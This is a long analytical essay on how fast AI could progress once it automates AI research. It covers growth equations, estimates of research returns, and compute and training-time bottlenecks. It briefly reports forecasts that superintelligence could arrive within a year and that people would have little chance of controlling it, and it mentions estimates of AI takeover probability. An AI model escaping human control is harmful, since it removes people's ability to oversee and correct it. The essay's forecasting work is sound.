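Economic history seems to offer a precedent for extreme acceleration. From 1252 to 1652, output per person in Britain grew by about 0.07% a year, a rate at which it would double in nearly a thousand years. Between 1850 and 1913 it grew by about 1.02% a year, roughly 15 times as fast. Someone in 1700 would have found such growth unbelievable, so perhaps we shouldn't dismiss the possibility of another tenfold acceleration.

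The economist Matt Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, thinks this analogy is misleading. Before the Industrial Revolution, years with ten times the average growth were fairly common, because ten times the average of 0.07% is only 0.7%, and growth varied by more than that from year to year. Today, a year with ten times the average growth would be extraordinary. Clancy estimates that an acceleration as large as the Industrial Revolution's, relative to the normal variation between years, would now raise growth in the leading economies to only about 2.8% a year.

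This is a useful correction to the idea that a tenfold acceleration has happened before and so could easily happen again. It is less useful as a forecast, because how much growth varied in the Middle Ages has no obvious connection to how much AI could speed it up. We might also learn little about AI capability even from a perfect forecast of growth.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They are writing about advanced economies, whereas Christiano's forecast covers the world. If they are roughly right, though, superintelligence could arrive and years could pass without output doubling within a four-year or one-year period, and Christiano's test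 would then be inconclusive.

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Philip Trammell makes a more basic objection, that GDP is a poor way to compare possible futures with different technologies. GDP tracks prosperity well when we compare countries today, or one country over time. But given two possible futures for 2046, he thinks we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth. Even a correct forecast of GDP is therefore a poor measure of how far technology has advanced, and a worse one of how much research that took.

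### What a smooth past leaves open

Competition is the best reason to expect AI progress to stay fairly smooth. If an easy change would make a product ten times better, a company with rivals has a strong incentive to find it before they do. It also has an incentive to release a version only slightly better than theirs.

Suppose a tenfold gain takes ten improvements of 26% each. If ten companies each find one and release it, the public sees ten small steps. If one company finds all ten in secret before releasing them, the public sees one tenfold jump. The research is the same in both cases, so we can learn a lot from the amount of competition about how progress will look from outside, but not about how much work is left.

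The same is true of the record as a whole. If people in a field have made one small improvement every month for thirty years, superintelligence might be 12 improvements away or 1,200. At that rate, human researchers alone would take a year to reach it in the first case and a century in the second, but the past thirty years would look identical in both. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know how many improvements remain, and we can't learn that from the history of ships and explosives.

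Past trends also came from human researchers working at human speed. Yudkowsky imagined people who think a million times as fast as we do, so that the period from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would take them about 21 hours of our time. He asked whether they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips. Their experiments and factories might slow them down, but it would be strange if they took exactly as long as we do. A historical trend can help us estimate human-only time, but not the research multiplier. Even estimating human-only time is complicated, because the number of researchers and the amount of equipment usually grew.

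The record counts somewhat against Byrnes, because he predicts one of the largest jumps ever and most technologies haven't had one. But the competition argument is weakest against scenarios like his. Companies spend enormous sums on improving language models, so an easy improvement to them probably won't go unnoticed for long. Far fewer people are working on the brain-like algorithm he envisions, and nobody is selling a mediocre version of it. If a neglected idea suddenly overtakes everything else, we should expect it to come from a field like that.

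### Christiano's view in November 2026

Christiano has become much more worried about speed since the 2018 forecast and the 2021 debate. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from 16 November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers stay on their current course and don't slow down. He said people would have very little chance of controlling such a system.

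Paul Christiano is still happy with many of his old predictions. But in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he said the most obvious way he has been wrong is that things have moved "way faster than I anticipated". The two recent developments that changed his mind the most were how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science, and METR's report on Anthropic. He thinks the evidence fits a rough doubling in the pace of AI progress over the last 6–12 months, even after allowing for diminishing returns and limited computing power.

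This doesn't mean that Yudkowsky won the debate, because Christiano correctly predicted that AI mediocre at self-improvement would come first. AI that only doubles the pace of progress is mediocre compared with what both of them expected later. Christiano's forecast that world output would double over four years before it doubled any faster looks weaker. Output is growing far too slowly to double in four years, and if superintelligence arrived within a year and doubled output almost immediately, there would be no time for a four-year doubling to come first. The forecast could still come true if factories, laws and customers delayed the economic effects for several years.

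We also can't infer from Christiano's new date how much research he thinks remains. If the coming year contained only two years of progress at the old pace, superintelligence within that year would mean that very little research remained. But Kokotajlo and Lifland fitted 118 years of human-only progress into about one calendar year by assuming that the multiplier would climb into the thousands. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the interview, Christiano thought ten years of AI progress could happen in one. That rate lies between the other two, and it doesn't imply that superintelligence is exactly ten years of progress away.

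He is now wary of using precedents to estimate the probability of an AI takeover. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), three lectures he gave in Toronto that month, he said we have no reference class for determining whether it is 10% or 50%.

He did offer a new precedent for the speed of research, though. He argued that AI had produced more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention. This is a better comparison than chimpanzees or steamships, since it involves today's AI doing research. But mathematicians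 can often check a proof without running an experiment, whereas AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. October's results are therefore good evidence that a research multiplier can rise very quickly when ideas are easy to test, but weaker evidence about fields where testing is harder.

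## Growth curves: when research feedback accelerates and when it fades

In 2008, during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky claimed that a loop in which AI improves itself should either peter out or explode. Anything steadier would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. But whether he is right depends on the equation for the loop. Under some equations, growth takes decades to peter out, and under others it speeds up forever without exploding.

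Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is fading.

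Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and the next doubling takes 4.5 papers and just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many would fit into eight months. In the borderline case, each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, and every doubling takes two months.

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, but progress fades only if the research needed for each doubling grows faster than the number of researchers.

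### The equation

Most recent models of the loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel, and is below 1 if they duplicate or interfere with one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays fixed, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

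Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort grows in step with software quality, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. If we choose units so that E equals A, the equation becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling now takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The returns to research, r, are λ/β, so doublings get longer if r is below 1, stay the same length if r is 1, and get shorter if r is above 1.

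The table shows nine doublings, which together make software 512 times better. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and λ is 1. In the last column, effort stays at its starting level, as it would if the original human researchers did all the work.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Nine doublings, effort growing with A | Nine doublings, effort fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 190 years | 49,000 years |
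| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 15 years | 2,400 years |
| 1 | the same | 3.4 years | 280 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 21 months | 71 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 15 months | 28 years |

Yudkowsky seems to be right about this equation, since r is unlikely to be exactly 1. But his two outcomes differ sharply only in the very long run, and superintelligence is presumably a finite distance away. Nine doublings take about four years if r is 0.95 and about three if r is 1.05. Although progress is fading in the first case and exploding in the second, someone living through either would have trouble telling which it was.

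Progress that eventually fades can also be very fast at first. In one of Eth and Davidson's cases, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. Eth and Davidson also suggest that people might keep growth near the borderline by restricting AI research when progress seems too fast and relaxing the rules when it seems too slow.

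Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the dichotomy fails for other equations. If dA/dt equals A · log(A), growth keeps accelerating but A never becomes infinite. Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time and about 24 million after two. This could happen if the number of AI researchers grew in proportion to their total output, and each of them became slightly more productive as their numbers rose. Ord says that only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, and slight duplication of effort would be enough to move growth outside that range.

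### A short takeoff can contain any amount of research

The equation also lets us compare the calendar length of a takeoff with the human-only time it would replace. Suppose A starts at 1. If effort stays fixed at 1, then dA/dt = c · A^(1−β). Collecting the A terms on one side gives A^(β−1) dA = c dt, and adding up both sides gives

time with fixed effort = (A^β − 1) / (cβ)

This grows without limit as the target A gets higher. If effort instead grows in step with A, the same method gives

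time with growing effort = (1 − A^−(λ−β)) / (c(λ−β))

When λ is larger than β, the term A^−(λ−β) shrinks towards zero as A rises. So the time to reach the target never exceeds 1/(c(λ−β)), however far away it is.

The first formula is the research total, D. If effort starts at 1, the research multiplier at any moment is A^λ. Summing A^λ over the shorter calendar time gives exactly (A^β − 1)/(cβ). A takeoff of a few months is therefore compatible with any value of D.

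Eth and Davidson illustrate the same point without algebra by measuring research in papers. In their explosive case, ten doublings require about 227 papers. A lone researcher writing one a month would need 19 years, but the growing workforce needs seven and a half months. Twenty doublings require about 13,300 papers, which would take the lone researcher 1,100 years and the growing workforce just under eight months. The second ten doublings therefore add less than two weeks for the workforce, though they would add nearly 1,100 years for the lone researcher.

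A quick takeoff therefore doesn't imply that superintelligence takes little research to reach, even though years of rapid progress would imply that the problem is hard.

### The September 2026 calculation

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Alan Chan, Sören Mindermann and twenty co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Eth and Davidson, estimated the equation's parameters. They averaged published estimates for three areas of AI research and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

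They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, because recent software improvements have doubled the efficiency of AI training about that often. Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of it takes about five weeks.

With fixed effort, the time needed for the same nine doublings depends on β, which we can't infer from the 17 months. If we assume a β of 0.5 for illustration, they would take about 27 years. With the value that Chan and colleagues used, they would take about 330 years.

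| β | λ | Calendar time | Human-only time | Research multiplier at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 17 months | 9 years | 54 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 17 months | 27 years | 260 |
| 1.01 | 1.40 | 17 months | 330 years | 6,200 |
| 2 | 2.39 | 17 months | 81,000 years | 3,000,000 |

Calendar time is the same in every row because it depends only on the difference between λ and β. Progress also ends up about 11 times as fast as it started in every row. The research multiplier is much larger than 11 because people working without AI would by then be progressing far more slowly than at the start. To tell the rows apart, someone would need to know how slowly people would have progressed without AI, as well as how fast software was improving.

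A λ of 1.40 is odd because economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as though they helped one another more than they got in one another's way. One possible explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimate includes gains that came partly from the chips. Keeping r at about 1.4 but setting λ to 1 hardly affects the forecast date, since nine doublings take 21 months instead of 17, but it cuts the amount of research by nearly four fifths, from 330 years of human-only time to about 70.

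Neither figure estimates the distance to superintelligence. The calculation stops after nine doublings because progress then passes ten times today's pace, and superintelligence might need three doublings or thirty.

The starting pace could also be faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least two million researchers, assuming that expert-level AI takes about as much computing to run as today's systems. Eth and Davidson guess that such a workforce might shorten the first doubling to a month or two. If it took one month, all nine doublings would take less than four months. The human-only time would be unchanged, because it depends on how fast people work.

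With the published values, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 19 months. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive ten years after AI takes over all AI research must therefore either explain what the equation leaves out or assume a much lower r. In the first table, the row where r is 0.7 roughly matches this forecast. Takeoff lasts 15 years, AI ends up multiplying research effort 512 times, and the gap contains 2,400 years of human-only research.

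### Each trip round the loop takes time

The infinite series of doublings fits into 19 months only because the later ones take almost no time. Real feedback comes in steps, because a better AI must be built and put to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the *generation time*. If it never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit into any finite period, and A stays finite no matter how large each improvement is. A can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Halving it with each cycle is quick enough, as in the earlier example of Good's machines. But if the cycles take 6 months, 6/2 months, 6/3 months and so on, the total time grows without limit.

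Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. Designing a new way to make chips can take decades and improving the main phase of training can take months, while an AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds. But the quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the rest improves too.

He considers it plausible that takeoff would go through several phases. AI would first push the growth rate up from its human pace. Growth would then settle at a much faster but constant rate, and finally level off.

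During the constant phase, the length of a takeoff again indicates how many doublings it required. If no doubling can take less than a month, 20 doublings take at least 20 months and 100 take more than eight years. In the idealised explosion, by contrast, 100 doublings take hardly any longer than 20.

Progress could still be fast. As Ord points out, AI that made research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year, even if the growth curve kept its old shape.

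### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over its own research by dividing the rate at which software has improved by the rate at which the total research behind it has grown. For a crude estimate covering algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson cite a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by roughly 7% a year, so r comes out at about 4. Eth and Davidson advise readers not to put much weight on that figure.

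The research organisation Epoch AI made more careful estimates for several fields, counting researchers as the input. For image recognition it found an r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were:

- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints
- 1.6 for how little data an AI needs in order to learn by trial and error
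- 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles

Eth and Davidson then adjusted these results by judgement. They thought that improvements after the main training, which multiply the gains from better training, might double r. New abilities that efficiency figures don't capture might double it again. This gave a range of about 1 to 4. But all the data came from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and researchers may have needed the extra chips to find the new algorithms. To estimate r with fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2.

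Their adjustments are as large as the differences they are trying to measure. Doubling the image-recognition figure of 1.4 twice gives 5.6, while the final range extends well below 1. A later paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and gave about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

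The three estimates of r behind the September calculation have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress fades. Chan and colleagues explain that the estimates count researchers by how many people have published in a field. If researchers in neighbouring fields contributed and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimates would be wrong. They would be too high if the software gains depended on growing computing power, as some of the transformer's did. But they mostly leave out improvements made after the main training, and including those would raise r.

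Several estimates above 1 are weaker evidence than they appear. Most of them compare efficiency gains with the number of researchers over a period when computing power was growing, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Sceptics often reply that ideas are getting harder to find. There is good evidence for this in chips, farming and drug development, where it has taken more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. AI researchers have also already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from the training data.

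This evidence shows that β is above zero, but the sceptic needs β to be larger than λ. Computer chips, for example, became much harder to improve, yet Davidson estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware, and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. This means that each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing five to seven times. These figures count spending on equipment as well as on people, so an r for researchers alone would be lower. A field can therefore need many more researchers every decade and still have returns high enough for an explosion, if its output could do the research.

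A stronger sceptical view, which we can call the *hard intelligence hypothesis*, is that each step up in intelligence requires more additional research ability than the previous step supplied. If this is true, r is below 1 for intelligence, whatever its value for the cost of running AI. Seed AI would set off a burst of progress, but each further gain would then take longer than the last, even with an enormous automated workforce. Someone who expects AI to multiply research a hundredfold and still take decades to reach superintelligence probably believes something like this.

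The estimates of r can't refute the hypothesis, because they mostly measure how much less compute AI now needs to match its earlier performance. They don't support it either. The estimate for chess, an r of 0.8, comes closest to supporting it, but chess is one narrow game.

Better data might not settle the question either. Whether growth explodes depends on how r behaves all the way up, and researchers can only measure the part of the climb behind them. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would clearly be accelerating. But Ord shows that this pattern could continue forever without A becoming infinite. He still counts a measured rate of return above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion, but recommends also tracking how that rate changes and how far generation times can fall. (He uses the letter r for 1+λ−β, so the figures in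 his paper aren't comparable with the ones here, although both definitions put the threshold at 1.)

### More copies or better researchers

When A measures efficiency, doubling it means the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Ord says such a model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as a lower bound, because AI could also spend its time making itself smarter.

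In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the usual equation treats quantity as a substitute for quality. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to believe, because research includes problems that none of the students would solve.

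His model separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work each unit of computing power produces on those tasks. It holds the number of human researchers fixed and treats tasks as only partial substitutes, so a laboratory can't make up for a missing experiment by writing ten times as much code.

In this model, efficiency gains alone can raise research output only up to a limit set by the tasks AI can't yet do. If AI can do half of the tasks, even an unlimited number of copies could raise output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. The limit rises to about 370-fold if AI can do 90% of tasks, and to more than 100,000-fold at 99%.

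Improving capability alone also has a limit. Suppose AI learns to do every research task, but the available chips can run only enough copies to match the human staff. Output then doubles, and further gains in capability don't raise it. The workforce can grow only if each copy uses less compute.

An explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve quickly enough, and the slower one limits the overall pace. Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each. For capability, which he infers from the length of tasks that AI can complete, he gets 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). For efficiency, he gets 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When he sampled the uncertain inputs at random, 49% of the draws produced an explosion, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them.

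The 49% figure mostly reflects uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, so it only tests whether AI's thinking could replace human thinking fast enough.

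His result is surprising, because people who doubt a software intelligence explosion often point to the things AI still can't do. On his numbers, AI is learning new research tasks fast enough to sustain the loop, and the greater danger is that the copies won't become cheap enough. But this assumes that AI keeps learning the remaining tasks at a steady rate. If the last few depend on judgement that current training hardly improves, capability would become the limit.

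"Efficiency" can also mean either training efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to create a system with given abilities, or running efficiency, which is how little it takes to use one. Running efficiency determines how many copies can run on a given set of chips, but most estimates of r come from training. More efficient training lets a company train a larger, usually more capable model on the same chips, but nobody knows how many extra researchers such a model is worth.

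Davidson handles this problem by converting researcher quality into an equivalent number of researchers. In one illustration, raising every researcher's ability by one standard deviation helps as much as having three times as many researchers, and makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If this continues for ten standard deviations, progress becomes about 58 times as fast, equivalent to having 59,000 times as many researchers. That number is only a conversion, and doesn't imply that 59,000 ordinary researchers could replace one genius. The calculation does assume that each standard deviation beyond the human range helps as much as the last one within it. Later ones might help more, because the first researcher smarter than all humans would find ideas that nobody else could reach. Davidson agrees that this is a large source of uncertainty.

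An efficiency explosion could also run its full course and leave most of the research between seed AI and superintelligence undone. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make today's kind of AI good at every intellectual task, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. A measure can even become infinite without anything dramatic happening. For example, if engineers track the average time between an AI's mistakes, that number goes to infinity when the AI stops making mistakes on the kind of task they test, though it may still be bad at everything else.

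### How far away are the limits?

No explosion continues forever, because there must be some best possible software for any given set of chips. As software approaches that limit, r falls to zero. How far software can improve before then affects how much an explosion would achieve.

Davidson and Houlden estimated that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient after AI takes over AI research. They equate that gain, 6 to 16 factors of ten, with 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. Part of it would bring the first such AI up to the learning efficiency of the human brain, and the other 4 to 10 factors of ten are how far they think software could go beyond the brain. To estimate that second part, they listed ways in which the brain is a poor learner. For example, people see little data compared with what an AI could use, much of what they see teaches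 them nothing useful, and they can't copy what they have learned into one another. Davidson and Houlden guessed how much fixing each weakness might improve efficiency and multiplied the guesses.

Davidson and Houlden thought that better data could make learning at least 3 and plausibly 300 times as efficient. One critic asked where such guesses came from and saw no argument that ruled out three thousand or three million. The critic worried that simulations and technical vocabulary would make the forecast look far better supported than its inputs were. Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that the paper repeatedly calls the estimates speculative. He accepted that the estimate for better data was especially weak and that its true uncertainty was wider than the simulation allowed.

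Another reader added up the high-end guesses and got 14 factors of ten, whereas the paper got 12 and then cut that to 10 because the total seemed extreme. Davidson reran the model with 16. The chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one year hardly changed, but the chance of fitting in more than ten years rose from roughly 15% to about 25%. The distance to the limits therefore matters most for forecasts of the largest explosions.

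Past progress is only a loose guide. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell a hundredfold in three years, and it found no clear case of a much larger gain at a fixed level of performance. A gain of sixteen factors of ten would be far larger. But those figures measure the computing power needed to reproduce an old ability, and an explosion would also involve new ones. The cost of a transistor fell by about eight factors of ten between 1969 and 2005, so gains of that size do sometimes happen.

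Physics doesn't narrow the range much either. Davidson estimated that a brain does about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, while the theoretical limit for ordinary computing is about 3 × 10^19, roughly six orders of magnitude higher. That limit applies only to the energy used per operation, and a better algorithm might need far fewer operations.

In the September equation, the distance to the limits has almost no effect on how long it takes to reach them. Six factors of ten are about 20 doublings and sixteen are about 53, but with λ − β at 0.39, the extra 33 doublings would take less than three days. This result isn't credible, because the equation assumes that r stays above 1 the whole way. Davidson thinks there is a good chance that r would fall below 1 within the first ten factors of ten, after which each doubling would take longer than the last.

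The limits affect D more directly. If superintelligence lies just below the best that software can do on the available chips, the last few doublings could account for nearly all the research in the gap. If it lies above that limit, D is infinite, because human-only time assumes fixed computing power.

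## Bottlenecks: when slow progress does not mean a hard problem

The AI researchers in the growth equation never have to wait for anything. Real ones would have to share a limited stock of chips, wait months for each new model to train, and get data from the outside world, and a government might order them to stop. Any of these constraints could stretch takeoff over years without making superintelligence a harder problem. How much they would stretch it depends on whether more or smarter researchers could find a way around them.

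### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are *substitutes* if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if it doesn't. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 for thinking and 50 for one-day experiments. If nobody can shorten or skip the experiments, infinitely fast thinking only doubles the pace, because the experiments still take 50 days. Thinking and experiments are complements in this case. But researchers with unlimited time to think might choose experiments so well that they need only 5 of the 50. The project would then take 5 days, a twentyfold speedup, because thinking would have replaced most of the experiments.

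Economists cover the range between these cases with a single formula, which Tom Davidson applies to AI research in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025):

pace = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour and K is computing power for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. The halves reflect Davidson's assumption that labour and computing power matter equally at the start. A lower ρ means labour is worse at replacing computing power. If ρ is below zero and K stays at 1, the pace cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however much labour AI adds.

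| ρ | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

The row for −1 corresponds to the hundred-day project with experiments that nobody can shorten. Epoch AI used −0.4, an estimate for workers and machines in American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would soon fizzle. Davidson reports that estimates for the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

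He thinks ρ for AI research lies between −0.2 and 0. The economic studies typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to equipment, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods ρ looks closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have most of. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days.

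Davidson also lists ways to make more progress with the same chips: catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it as soon as the result is clear, and working on prompts and tools, which need little computing power. He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, partly from talking to AI researchers, though this is only a judgement. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute by a factor of 100,000 within a year.

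Greenblatt objected that the formula puts a low ceiling on progress from any starting point. He imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of the normal speed. Using a low ρ, Bob would conclude that billions of superintelligences could make his field only a few times faster. But today's researchers are already far more than a few times faster than Bob. Greenblatt added that computing power for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour by only three or four. If computing power and labour were strong complements, labour should by now be the bottleneck, and adding more of it would help enormously.

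### The slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the same question by asking how much a laboratory would lose with less researcher time. They imagine three companies with equal amounts of computing power, counted in years of use of an Nvidia H100 chip:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
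| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading company | A normal mixture | The world's best 100 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 AI researchers think fifty times as fast as people, so they do fifty years of research in one calendar year.

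Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. He argues that if losing that much labour makes research ten times slower, gaining a similar amount should make it at least ten times faster, and his best guess is 20 times. To allow for the parallelization penalty, he increases AutomatedCorp's staff fiftyfold but cuts SlowCorp's only fivefold.

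But slowing down thinking can affect progress much more than speeding it up. In the hundred-day project, thinking fifty times as slowly would stretch the work to 2,550 days, about 25 times as long. Thinking fifty times as fast would only cut it to 51 days, about doubling the pace. Someone could therefore agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect little from AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the usual water ruins the harvest but a hundred times as much hardly improves it.

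They reply that this requires human researchers to be near the point where extra labour stops helping, and they see no particular reason to expect that. Aliens who had our chips but thought fifty times as slowly as we do could worry that faster researchers would be useless to them. They would be wrong, because we are those faster researchers. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that today's balance is special, but it doesn't show how far we are from the point where extra labour stops helping.

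Some readers of *Slow corporations* thought the comparison exaggerated the loss. One argued that nobody knows how to use the 625,000 chips SlowCorp would have for each employee, because the industry developed its methods with far fewer. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated its experiments earlier and would do better, but the reader found such a company too hard to imagine to guess how much better. Another reader expected a speedup closer to 10 than 20, since a thousand research groups might keep finding the same twenty insights.

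One commenter said that anybody who accepted the comparison would have to accept foom. The reply claimed only that expecting a speedup of more than 15x makes a software intelligence explosion look likely, and that whether to expect such a speedup is one of the biggest cruxes in practice. The speedup also affects estimates of how much research superintelligence requires. A forecaster who expects AutomatedCorp to need ten more years to reach superintelligence must either accept that the remaining research would take humans alone 150 years or reject the 15x speedup.

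### Which experiments count

As software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments on models of a given ability. Davidson argues that this removes much of the bottleneck, because the number of experiments grows along with the number of AI researchers.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are useful. If an experiment needs 1% of a company's chips, the company can run only a hundred at a time, however efficient its software becomes. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving. He also thinks researchers could extrapolate from smaller experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing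 power.

But OpenAI was predicting how a known method would behave at a larger scale, which is easier than discovering a new one. A reader of the slow-corporations post asked whether researchers could have developed reasoning models or tool use by running endless experiments on models as small as GPT-2. Those models may have been too weak to learn either skill, in which case researchers would have gained nothing from the experiments.

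A reply suggested that AutomatedCorp could settle for a final model small enough that it could run many experiments near full size. This might mean using 1,000 times less training compute, a loss equal to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal pace, the company would make that up in under three months, but only if it can learn what it needs to know from small models.

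In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI estimate the returns to research, r, using data on OpenAI since 2022. Its computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research output, total input grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, and dividing this by the growth in input gives an r of roughly 0.95.

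That is close to the threshold of 1, but it includes the contribution of new chips. If computing power stays fixed and only labour grows, Ho and Whitfill cut r to a third of its value, or about 0.3, and progress fades. A thousand times as much labour would then make research only ten times as fast, if researchers don't duplicate one another's work. But if better software increases the number of useful experiments as fast as it increases the number of researchers, both inputs grow and r doesn't need to be cut.

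Ho and Whitfill think more modelling of existing data will settle little, partly because it applies economists' models far outside the conditions they were built for. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how many useful innovations each group finds. They would also test how often a method that works in small training runs works in large ones, and how much apparent software progress comes from better data. They concede a full test at the largest scale would need enough chips for a leading company's training run, so very few organisations could do it.

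### Waiting for training runs

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates that training a leading model takes about three months and asks whether that wait would stop progress from accelerating.

Davidson thinks the time needed to train new models would only slow the acceleration. When researchers double training efficiency, they can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. In his median case, software has to double about five times before its rate of improvement doubles. If researchers use one more doubling to shorten training runs, the total is six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an aggressive case where one doubling would have been enough, they need two.

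This calculation assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as AI takes over more of the research. Davidson also modelled AI taking over the research suddenly, with software progress already about ten times as fast as today. The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in his model.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
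|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

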